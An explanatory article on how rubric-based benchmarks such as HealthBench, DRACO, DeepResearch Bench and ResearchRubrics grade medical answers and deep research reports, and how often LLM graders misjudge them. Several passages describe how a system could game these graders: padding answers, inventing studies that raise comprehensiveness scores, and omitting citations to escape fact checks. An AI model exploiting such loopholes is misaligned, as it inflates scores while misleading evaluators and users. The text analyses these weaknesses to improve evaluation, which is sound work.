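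Two models from different companies can still agree well on whether an answer meets a criterion. When Dixit and Hosseini tested several graders on medical rubrics, agreement on these decisions was between 0.74 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Neither kind of agreement shows whether the doctors wrote the right criteria.

### HealthBench Professional and longer answers

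Doctors who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 0.13, less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is probably because busy doctors write short replies and a long rubric favours answers that cover many points, rather than because GPT-3.5 Turbo gives better medical advice. Doctors who had help from April 2025 models scored 0.48, almost the same as the models alone.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests AI systems on work that doctors themselves might give them. Its 525 tasks come from real queries by 190 doctors and cover reasoning about a patient's diagnosis and treatment, writing documents such as clinical notes, and finding evidence. Farrow and colleagues report that its rubrics average 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench conversations they sampled.

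OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models are mostly due to chance. In its internal tests, gains on the Professional version also predicted gains on other evaluations better than gains on the original did.

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria on either benchmark, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the rule for HealthBench Professional is:

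Adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points, and shorter ones gain them at the same rate. The rate is 2.99 points for the original HealthBench, 3.92 for a selection of difficult conversations called HealthBench Hard, and only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. These figures presumably reflect how much length raises scores on each test. The system card cites the HealthBench Professional paper for the procedure behind them. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the adjustment.

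GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters and had a raw score of 68.2. The adjustment is 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500 = 3.5, which leaves 64.7. The table compares it with two versions of its predecessor, GPT-5.6:

| | Professional, raw | Average length | Professional, adjusted | HealthBench, raw | Average length | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
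| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |

On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment hardly affects the comparison between Astra and Sol, because their answers are about the same length. On the original HealthBench, it changes which model scores highest. Terra has the highest raw score, 1.8 points ahead of Astra, but its answers are about 500 characters longer, and after the adjustment it is 1.3 points behind Astra.

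The rule only weakly discourages padding on HealthBench Professional. Suppose a task has two positive criteria of equal weight and an answer meets one of them. Meeting the other would add 50 points to the answer's raw score, while adding 500 characters would subtract 1.47 points from its adjusted score. The extra text therefore raises the expected adjusted score if it has more than about a 3% chance of meeting the second criterion. If the rule applies to answers of any length, it also gives a blank reply 4 × 1.47 = 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where Astra's adjusted score is 36.6. A leading model wouldn't benefit from giving blank replies, but this bonus makes low adjusted scores hard to interpret.

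Like the length allowance in TREC's 2003 trial, the adjustment treats every sentence alike. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score by as much as a polite closing paragraph of the same length, unless the rubric rewards the warning.

### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

To find out whether the criteria register serious errors, Farrow and colleagues, a team at the University of Oxford, planted errors in answers and graded them again. They published the results in September 2026. They began with answers from OpenAI's o3 and a list of 13 types of medical error that earlier research had documented in language models. The procedure had four steps:

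1. **Choose the errors.** Two models decided which types could apply to an answer, and both had to agree. A dosage error, for instance, makes sense only if the answer mentions a drug.
2. **Insert one error.** Another model changed the answer to include a single error and left the rest alone. It didn't see the rubric, so it couldn't aim for gaps in the criteria or avoid them.
3. **Check the change.** A program checked that the edit was small enough. For a dosage error, the limit was six tokens. A further model checked that the error was present, could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. Answers that failed got one more attempt.
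4. **Grade both versions.** The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately, using the same rubric.

This produced 1,921 pairs of answers for HealthBench, from a sample of 500 conversations, and several thousand more for LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional.

Twelve clinicians (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two of them looked at each pair, with the change highlighted, and judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

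In one pair, the original answer about a child's ear infection suggested paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen for pain, and the altered one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected, because aspirin can harm children. Another altered answer supported a correct figure about hair transplants with an invented study of 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to the operation. Reviewers disagreed mostly about changes like this one, which added false authority, certainty or urgency without contradicting the answer's main advice.

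A useful rubric should give the original answer a higher score than the altered one. In most pairs, the scores were the same:

| | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The last column is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, and one that scored every pair as a tie would get 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. HealthBench's 0.599 is the best of the three but is much closer to 0.5 than to 1.

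Even the 31% for HealthBench may overstate how often an error lowers the score. The altered answers were supposed to be worse, so most of the 11% that scored higher probably did so because the grader's verdicts vary slightly between runs. If that variation favours each version equally often, it also explains about 11 of the 31 percentage points, and the error itself lowered the score in only about one pair in five.

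HealthBench Professional's very short rubrics probably explain much of its high rate of ties, since two criteria can't cover many facts. OpenAI recommends this benchmark and finds it the most informative about progress at the frontier, but its scores changed least when an answer contained a planted error. A test can separate stronger models from weaker ones without being sensitive to individual mistakes.

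The result doesn't depend much on which model inserted the errors. When two other models inserted them, the original HealthBench answer scored higher in 31% and 32% of the pairs. Farrow and colleagues also regraded one set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and a tie was still the most common result.

### Which errors the rubrics missed

Results differ widely between types of error, which the average doesn't show. The table combines the HealthBench results with the clinicians' reviews. It leaves out failures to ask for more information, for which there were only six pairs. The clinicians' percentages are rough because each type had only 18 reviews.

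| Planted error | Clinicians: could change care | Original scored higher | Tie | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 73% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 34% | 0.774 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient | 94% | 57% | 39% | 0.761 |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 47% | 42% | 0.675 |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 56% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 56% | 0.593 |
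| Overgeneralised conclusion | 67% | 20% | 70% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 69% | 0.541 |
| Unjustified certainty | 67% | 18% | 73% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 67% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 72% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 66% | 0.516 |

Every reviewer thought that a wrong dose or threshold (a number that determines what to do, such as a blood pressure target) could change a patient's care. But HealthBench was statistically no better than chance at distinguishing answers with either error from answers without it.

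Errors that hardly matter seem to explain only a small part of the low average. Invented evidence makes up more than a fifth of the HealthBench pairs, and in half their reviews of it, clinicians said it wouldn't change the patient's care. But based on the published figures for each type, leaving out all four types on which the clinicians disagreed most (invented evidence, unjustified certainty, extra diagnoses and too much urgency) raises the average only from about 0.59 to 0.62.

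A stronger objection is that the errors are artificial. Real models may make different kinds of errors, or several related ones that are easier to spot. The experiment shows that a HealthBench score can stay the same when an answer becomes dangerous, but not how often this happens with the errors current models make.

### Expected and unexpected errors

A doctor writing a rubric starts with what a good answer should contain. For a patient with chest pain, one criterion will almost certainly be that the answer recommends urgent care. If the answer is altered to advise waiting, it no longer meets that criterion and loses the points, even though the doctor wrote no criterion about that mistake. An answer altered to recommend the wrong treatment often loses points too, because the rubric is likely to include the right one.

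A wrong dose is different because an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol for pain". The doctor would have to put the correct dose in the criterion, and do the same for every other number an answer might mention. An invented study or an extra diagnosis is even harder to plan for, because it adds something new and leaves all the expected points in place. This is why the gardener's rubric missed the false remark about clay pots.

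Another experiment by Farrow and colleagues supports this explanation. They used 490 medical questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs each correct answer with a false but plausible one. They graded both answers with different rubrics. One rubric had 12 general criteria, such as "the response must be medically accurate". Another was specific to each question and had about 29 criteria that named the relevant facts.

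With the general rubric, the result depended on the grader's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 achieved a discrimination of 0.79, but the small model Qwen3-14B reached only 0.58. On the hardest questions, Qwen scored the false answer higher in 47% of the pairs and the correct one higher in only 26%. With the specific rubric, Qwen also reached 0.79, because it could look for the facts stated in the rubric instead of relying on its own knowledge. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, discrimination on the hardest questions fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 4% to 39%.

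The program that wrote the specific rubrics could read the research summary behind the correct answer, an advantage few other rubrics would have. On HealthBench itself, question-specific criteria did only slightly better than criteria shared across many questions (0.61 to 0.54). Naming facts in a criterion helps only if they are the facts that a wrong answer gets wrong.

Farrow and colleagues added a negative criterion for each type of error to the rubrics for some of the HealthBench pairs. With these criteria, the grader detected 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the answers with too much urgency and 62% of the wrong treatments. But the criteria described exactly the kinds of error that the researchers had planted, and checking for those is much easier than finding whatever a new model gets wrong. The grader also often marked real studies as invented, especially if they had appeared after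 its training data ended.

### A web search for errors that the rubrics missed

A grader that checks every statement doesn't need anyone to predict the error. Farrow and colleagues therefore applied a simplified version of SAFE, which splits an answer into statements and looks for support on the web. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original and altered answers had the same rubric score, excluding errors of omission.

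The program extracted the planted error as a checkable statement in 88.7% of the pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It did best on some of the error types that are hardest to predict, including wrong doses, invented evidence and extra diagnoses.

But the check also marked statements in 55.3% of the original answers as unsupported. Nobody had checked whether the original answers were correct, so these could be false alarms or real mistakes by o3. Either way, the check can't yet serve as a simple pass-or-fail test, because rejecting every answer with a marked statement would reject more than half of the originals. In ordinary use, there is also no unaltered version to compare with.

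Part of the problem may be that the web doesn't always have a clear source for a detailed medical statement. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching a collection of medical texts instead, as a method called MedScore does, but they found this too expensive to test. A search for supporting sources would still miss omissions, which the rubric is better able to detect. Because the two methods have partly opposite weaknesses, using both makes more sense than replacing one with the other.

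### Faulty criteria

A rubric can also mislead when it covers the right subject but its criteria are badly written. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models check each of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against an existing list of common faults. The table shows how many criteria GPT-5.4, their main checker, marked as faulty, and how many at least three of the five models marked as faulty.

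| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the wrong thing or is too strict | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Uses subjective terms without defining them | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Combines several requirements | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Needs a fact-check but gives no source or limits | 23.3% | 20.6% |

The majority also found that 89.1% of the rubrics lacked a criterion for something the conversation called for. This is consistent with the errors that the rubrics missed in the Oxford experiment, though a missing requirement isn't the same as an unforeseen error.

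These percentages are weak evidence. The five models disagreed about which criteria were faulty (their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.30 on the scale where 0 is chance), and no doctors checked their verdicts. It would be surprising if more than half of the criteria that doctors wrote and vetted tested the wrong thing. Dixit and Hosseini advise against treating any one model's figures as the true rate.

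Their evidence on combined requirements is better, because they changed the criteria and measured what happened. HealthBench Professional has many criteria that begin with "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split each one into separate criteria with equal shares of the points, then had the same grader score the same answers again. For a criterion worth 6 points with three parts, the split works like this:

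| Original wording | Parts the answer meets | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| All of three | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Splitting "at least one" criteria should therefore lower scores, and splitting "all" criteria should raise them. If the grader had merely become stricter or more lenient the second time, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction.

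As predicted, the scores moved in opposite directions. In conversations with "at least one" criteria, scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers fell by 8.4 points when the same model graded them and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 did. In conversations with "all" criteria, they rose by 18.9 points. The changes over the whole benchmark were much smaller because many conversations have neither kind of criterion. Dixit and Hosseini also split both kinds and compared six models under the same grader. Every model lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points, depending on the grader, and the ranking stayed the same.

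Splitting negative criteria has the opposite effect. If an answer loses 6 points for making at least one of three mistakes, it loses only 2 for a single mistake after the criterion is split. In MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental health conversations, more than half of the "at least one" criteria are negative, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting the MentalHealthBench criteria raised most models' scores, by up to 1.8 points, again without changing the ranking.

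A change in the score doesn't prove that the original wording was wrong. If any one of three antibiotics would cure an infection, a doctor can reasonably give full points for naming one, and splitting the criterion would reward an answer for listing all three. If the three parts are separate warning signs a patient needs to know, naming one isn't enough. Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing combined requirements as separate criteria, but leave clinicians to judge which version better reflects the quality of an answer.

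## DRACO: grading long research reports for accuracy and completeness

"Deep research" systems are AI agents that search the web many times, read what they find and write a report with citations. A report can be several thousand words long, while a reply on HealthBench is usually a few hundred. Perplexity, which sells one of these systems, released a benchmark for them in February 2026. *DRACO* (2026) describes the benchmark's 100 tasks, each with a rubric of about 40 criteria. Perplexity staff and an assistant professor at Harvard Business School wrote the paper, according to Harvard.

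### Writing the tasks and the criteria

The team started with 1,000 requests that Perplexity users made in autumn 2025 and that had gone badly, as shown by signs such as a thumbs-down on the reply. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific by adding the user's job, the sources to use, a longer time period or more countries. For example, a short query about cameras became a request from a New York fashion photographer to compare three models, including their cost over three years. Another filter removed tasks where experts would probably disagree about what makes a good answer. From the rest, the team chose a set of 100 with the same mix of subjects as requests on Perplexity.

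Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then developed the rubrics in four stages:

1. One expert drafts a rubric with help from a language model, which takes 45 to 60 minutes.
2. A second expert suggests changes or recommends dropping the task.
3. Perplexity's own system attempts the task. If it scores above 90%, the first expert has to revise the rubric. This happened with about 45% of the tasks.
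4. Another subject expert and an AI expert review the result. They sent about 10% of the rubrics back to the start.

The criteria fall into four groups:

| Group | Criteria per task | Negative criteria per task | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 | −500 to +20 |
| Breadth and depth | 8.6 | 1.1 | −100 to +10 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 1.8 | −50 to +20 |
| Citations | 4.8 | 0.9 | −150 to +10 |

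About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and nearly all of those reward stating a specific fact correctly rather than penalize an error. A report fails such a criterion if it omits the fact or gets it wrong, so the "factual accuracy" score is closer to a measure of coverage than of precision.

The largest deductions are for medical advice that could hurt someone. They range from 50 points for harmful guidance to 500 for a dangerous recommendation, while deductions in other subjects are typically 10 to 25 points. A medical task has about 29 positive criteria. If each were worth 10 points, a report that met them all would earn about 290 points, and a single dangerous recommendation would cancel all of them.

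### From criteria to a score

The grader gives no half marks, and the normalised score follows the same formula as on HealthBench, except that each task's score can't fall below 0%. The pass rate ignores the weights:

Pass rate = (positive criteria met + negative criteria avoided) ÷ number of all criteria

One published task is to explain who counts as an independent director under NASDAQ stock exchange rules, who doesn't, and which companies must have such directors on their boards. The criteria and weights in this table are invented, and a real rubric would be several times longer.

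| Criterion | Weight | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the company's executives and employees don't qualify | +10 | Met | Met |
| States that former employees must wait three years | +10 | Met | Met |
| Gives the $120,000 limit on pay for work outside the board | +10 | Met | Met |
| Explains which companies are exempt from the usual requirement | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Sets out the rules in a clear list | +5 | Met | Met |
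| Cites NASDAQ's own rulebook | +5 | Met | Met |
| Presents another exchange's rule as NASDAQ's | −20 | Not met | Met |
| Cites a source that doesn't exist | −15 | Not met | Not met |

Report 1 earns 40 of the 50 positive points, a normalised score of 80%. Report 2 earns all 50 but loses 20 for the wrong rule, so it scores 60%. Both have a pass rate of 87.5%, because each fails one of the eight criteria.

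The pass rate depends less on how the experts chose the weights, but a dangerous error counts the same as an untidy list. A blank report also gets a pass rate of about 11%, because it avoids every negative criterion.

### Results

Perplexity's team used Gemini 3 Pro as the main grader. The table gives the pass rate and normalised scores in percent. The two Claude entries are ordinary models with web search and a tool for running code, not deep research products.

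| | Pass rate | Overall score | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 72.8 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 70.9 | 67.2 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 62.7 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 56.9 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
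| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.2 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 35.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 48.0 | 41.9 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 42.5 |

Every system scored highest on presentation, so good presentation is weak evidence that a report is correct. The weights didn't change the overall ranking, but they did separate Perplexity's two versions in medicine. Both had a pass rate of 79.2%, but the normalised score was 80.5% with Opus 4.6 and 73.6% with Opus 4.5.

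Perplexity's own system came first overall, and one of its two versions led in every group and every subject. The benchmark's tasks came from requests that Perplexity had handled badly, and the experts revised a rubric whenever its system did very well, which should lower its scores. But the team also rewrote the requests to include the kinds of detail that had led to good results on Perplexity, which could raise them.

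### Changing the grader

The team graded the same reports again with two other models:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
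| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

GPT-5.2 scored the winner 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro did. When Gemini 3 Pro graded the reports five times, its scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. A grader can therefore score very consistently and still differ widely from another grader.

*DRACO* describes the order of the systems as stable, which is true of the top four. But OpenAI's o3 system beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini 3 Pro is the grader, loses to it by 9.3 with Sonnet 4.5, and is almost level with it with GPT-5.2. Some gaps also nearly disappear when the grader changes. The older Perplexity version leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro, but by only 0.6 with GPT-5.2 and 0.2 with Sonnet 4.5.

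Sonnet 4.5 may favour models from its own company, Anthropic. It scored the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, and no other system more than 5 points higher. However, GPT-5.2 also scored Opus 4.5 slightly above o3, which, like GPT-5.2, is made by OpenAI, so Gemini 3 Pro may instead have graded Opus 4.5 too harshly. The graders ran with little or no reasoning before each verdict, and different settings might have narrowed the differences.

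Other organisations later used different graders. In June 2026 the tracking site Steel.dev listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%, followed by other Claude models. Anthropic had run these tests itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used the same grader and reported 73.2% for its M3 model. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and reported 65.3% for Claude Fable 5 on the 93 tasks that the model's content filters didn't block.

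Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's tests and 58.8% in OpenRouter's. The tests used different setups as well as different graders, so the grader may not explain the whole gap, but neither score can be ranked against Perplexity's 70.5%. Nobody can add new systems to the original scale, because Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available.

### DeepResearch Bench: quality relative to a reference report

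*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades the quality of a report separately from the quality of its citations. Its 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, come from people with a PhD or long experience in the field.

The part that scores quality is called RACE. A language model first removes all citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the grading. The grader then sets weights for four qualities (comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability), writes criteria for each, and scores the report side by side with a reference report on the same task:

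RACE score = 100 × report's score ÷ (report's score + reference report's score)

A score of 50 means the grader rated the report and the reference equally. If it gave the report 9 and the reference 6, the score would be 60. Du and colleagues compare the two because graders tend to give high marks to everything when they see one report at a time.

On 50 tasks, RACE picked the same report from a pair as human experts did 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68%). Agreement fell to 67% without the reference report but stayed at 71% without the weights. But the experts rated the same four qualities as RACE, and factual accuracy isn't one of them, so their agreement with RACE doesn't show that it detects false statements.

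The reference reports came from Google's deep research system in April 2025. Google's system also had the highest RACE score in the original results, 48.9, with a Google model as the grader. OpenAI's system scored 47.0 and Perplexity's 42.3. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results with the same references and GPT-5.5 as the grader: 55.3 for Meituan's own system, 55.0 for ChatGPT's, 53.4 for Claude's and 50.2 for Gemini's. The formula makes progress look small, since a score of 55 means the grader rated a report about 22% higher than its reference.

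The other part, FACT, checks citations. A model lists each cited statement with the web address it cites and removes duplicates. It then reads each page and decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that are supported, and "effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per report. In 2025 Gemini had a citation accuracy of 81% with 111 effective citations, and Perplexity had 90% with 31. That implies roughly 25 unsupported pairs in a Gemini report and three in a Perplexity one. Whether Gemini's result is better depends on how a reader weighs 80 more supported statements against 22 more unsupported ones. Meituan's newer results don't include FACT scores.

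### ResearchRubrics: one combined score

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single rubric score, like DRACO's. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria with weights from −5 to +5. People wrote every criterion without help from a language model. Most of the writers had a science or engineering background and weren't specialists in the task's subject.

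The grader can give half marks, including half of a deduction. Unlike on DRACO, a very bad report can score below zero, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains. Half marks raised the scores by 6 to 8 points without changing the order:

| | With half marks | Without half marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

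Graders matched human verdicts better without half marks (macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76) than with them (0.53 to 0.57). Some of that difference is unavoidable, because it is harder to agree on three options than on two.

Perplexity's system, which won on DRACO, came last here. The version tested here was older, so the result doesn't prove that DRACO favours its maker. Length may partly explain the result, since Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,800 words and Gemini's about 7,500. Longer Gemini reports also tended to score somewhat higher than shorter Gemini reports, and the same was true of OpenAI's (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). On DRACO, however, Perplexity won with much shorter output than Gemini or OpenAI's o3 system.

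In Meituan's tests from September 2026, its own system scored 79.8% on ResearchRubrics, ahead of ChatGPT's with 74.2% and Claude's with 72.9%.

### A thorough report with invented facts

Suppose that Report 3 on independent directors meets all six positive criteria and adds two inventions. It states, without a citation, that NASDAQ expelled 14 companies last year for breaking the rule. It also describes a made-up study and cites a real web page that doesn't mention it. With the invented rubric above, Report 3 would score 100%, because neither negative criterion covers these claims. The three benchmarks would treat them as follows:

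| | Invented claim without a citation | Invented claim with a real but irrelevant citation |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO | Deduction only if a negative criterion covers it | Same, or a lost point for citations |
| DeepResearch Bench, RACE | No check | No check |
| DeepResearch Bench, FACT | Not counted | Lowers citation accuracy |
| ResearchRubrics | Deduction only if a negative criterion covers it | Same, or a lost point for citations |

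DRACO has some broad negative criteria, such as one for including unsupported claims. The grader must recognise that a claim is unsupported, but the published procedure has no separate step for opening the cited pages. The grader also gives one verdict on this criterion for the whole report, so a report with 30 invented claims loses no more points than a report with one. If a task has 35 positive criteria worth 10 points each, a typical deduction of 10 to 25 points lowers the score by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

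The deductions on ResearchRubrics are small too, even for serious errors. Sharma and colleagues reserve −4 and −5 for errors that make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. But if the positive criteria add up to 75 points, a report that meets them all and contains one −5 error still scores 70/75 = 93%. DRACO's 500-point deduction prevents such a high score in medicine, provided that an expert foresaw the error.

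A made-up study could even raise a report's score on DeepResearch Bench, because RACE rewards comprehensiveness and insight, and the study may appear to add both. FACT would catch the false citation, but a system could avoid that by leaving the citation out. TREC's RAG track prevents this by giving a sentence without a citation no credit for support. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* notes that FACT also doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

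*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls the lack of a dedicated benchmark for hallucinations in deep research a critical gap and introduces DeepHalluBench to fill it. The gap matters more now that developers also use rubrics to train models. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with rubric scores as its reward. The model's score on ResearchRubrics rose from 33.0% to 50.3%, close to the 51.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved with the same search tools. The reward had no negative weights, so an invented claim would not lower it unless the claim caused the report to fail a positive criterion.

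## How often graders misjudge an answer

A formula that weighs errors and omissions sensibly can still produce a wrong score if the grader labels a supported statement as unsupported or accepts an invented one. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people label a set of answers, run the grader on the same answers and compare the results.

As the choice of judges for FACTS Grounding showed, simply counting matches flatters a grader when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

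κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and a program that marks every statement as supported scores 0. Balanced accuracy, another correction, averages the share of good answers the grader passes and the share of bad answers it catches, so the same program scores 50%.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software for grading with rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three deep research systems against 931 criteria. The two graders gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, but they would have agreed on about 54% of the verdicts by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53.

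Even so, both graders ranked the three systems in the same order. Mistakes on single criteria partly cancel out over 65 questions, which is also why TREC's automatic grading matched human grading better on system rankings than on scores for single questions. The order of the top two systems was less certain. Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Sonnet as the grader but not with Flash. The benchmark's creators, who used an older Claude model, had found OpenAI slightly ahead.

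### Mistakes in the human labels

People mislabel answers too. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators in two rounds to check answers against long reference texts. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

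*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked two older sets of labelled news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in the summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models and the original label didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller set rose from 88% to 96%.

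These figures probably favour the models. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they read each model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they couldn't find errors that the models and the original annotators shared. Still, a grader that agrees with people 90% of the time isn't necessarily wrong in the other 10% of cases.

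### Detecting unsupported statements

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested Vectara's grader and many others on FaithBench, the collection of summaries in which annotators separated benign hallucinations from unwanted ones. Its main comparison used only clean summaries and those with unwanted hallucinations. The best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. FaithBench is deliberately hard, and the best graders reached 83% to 85% on three other collections.

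Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which shows the grader nine other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations that people found in them. With this help, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The table compares its verdicts with the human labels:

| Human label | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 176 | 27 |
| Benign hallucination | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
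| Unwanted hallucination | 74 | 322 |

FaithJudge missed 19% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and flagged 13% of the clean ones. It was better at ranking the ten models that wrote the summaries. Of the 45 pairs of models, it put six in the opposite order from the human annotators, while Vectara's older grader reversed 16. If there were no ties, Kendall's τ is about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the older grader.

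FaithJudge requires people to annotate several summaries of every article first. That is practical for a benchmark that reuses the same articles, but FaithJudge can't grade an answer about a new document.

TRIVIA+, a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 3,224 answers to questions about reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but about 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Its F1 score was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The score of a small model the team trained for the task fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50.

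Chen and colleagues also report that natural errors are harder to detect than errors a model makes on request. The small trained model had an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset in which ChatGPT had been asked to write wrong answers, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. It may have learned to recognise the style of the requested wrong answers.

The evidence that Claude does worse on natural errors, however, is weaker than its F1 scores suggest. Its F1 fell from 0.83 on the made-to-order errors to 0.62 and 0.69 on the natural ones, but F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, and they were rarer in the natural sets than in the made-to-order set, half of which was wrong. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common errors are. Calculated from the published figures, it was about 82% on the made-to-order errors, 83% on the first natural set and 77% on TRIVIA+.

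### Favouritism and prior knowledge

FACTS Grounding found that graders sometimes favour their own company's models, but leniency can look like favouritism. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, compared two models on questions that the supplied text only partly covered. It graded the answers first with a Claude Haiku model and then with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which found many more added claims in both models' answers. The comparison between the models depended on the grader. The paper attributes most of the gap to Haiku's leniency, but it didn't test a grader from another company.

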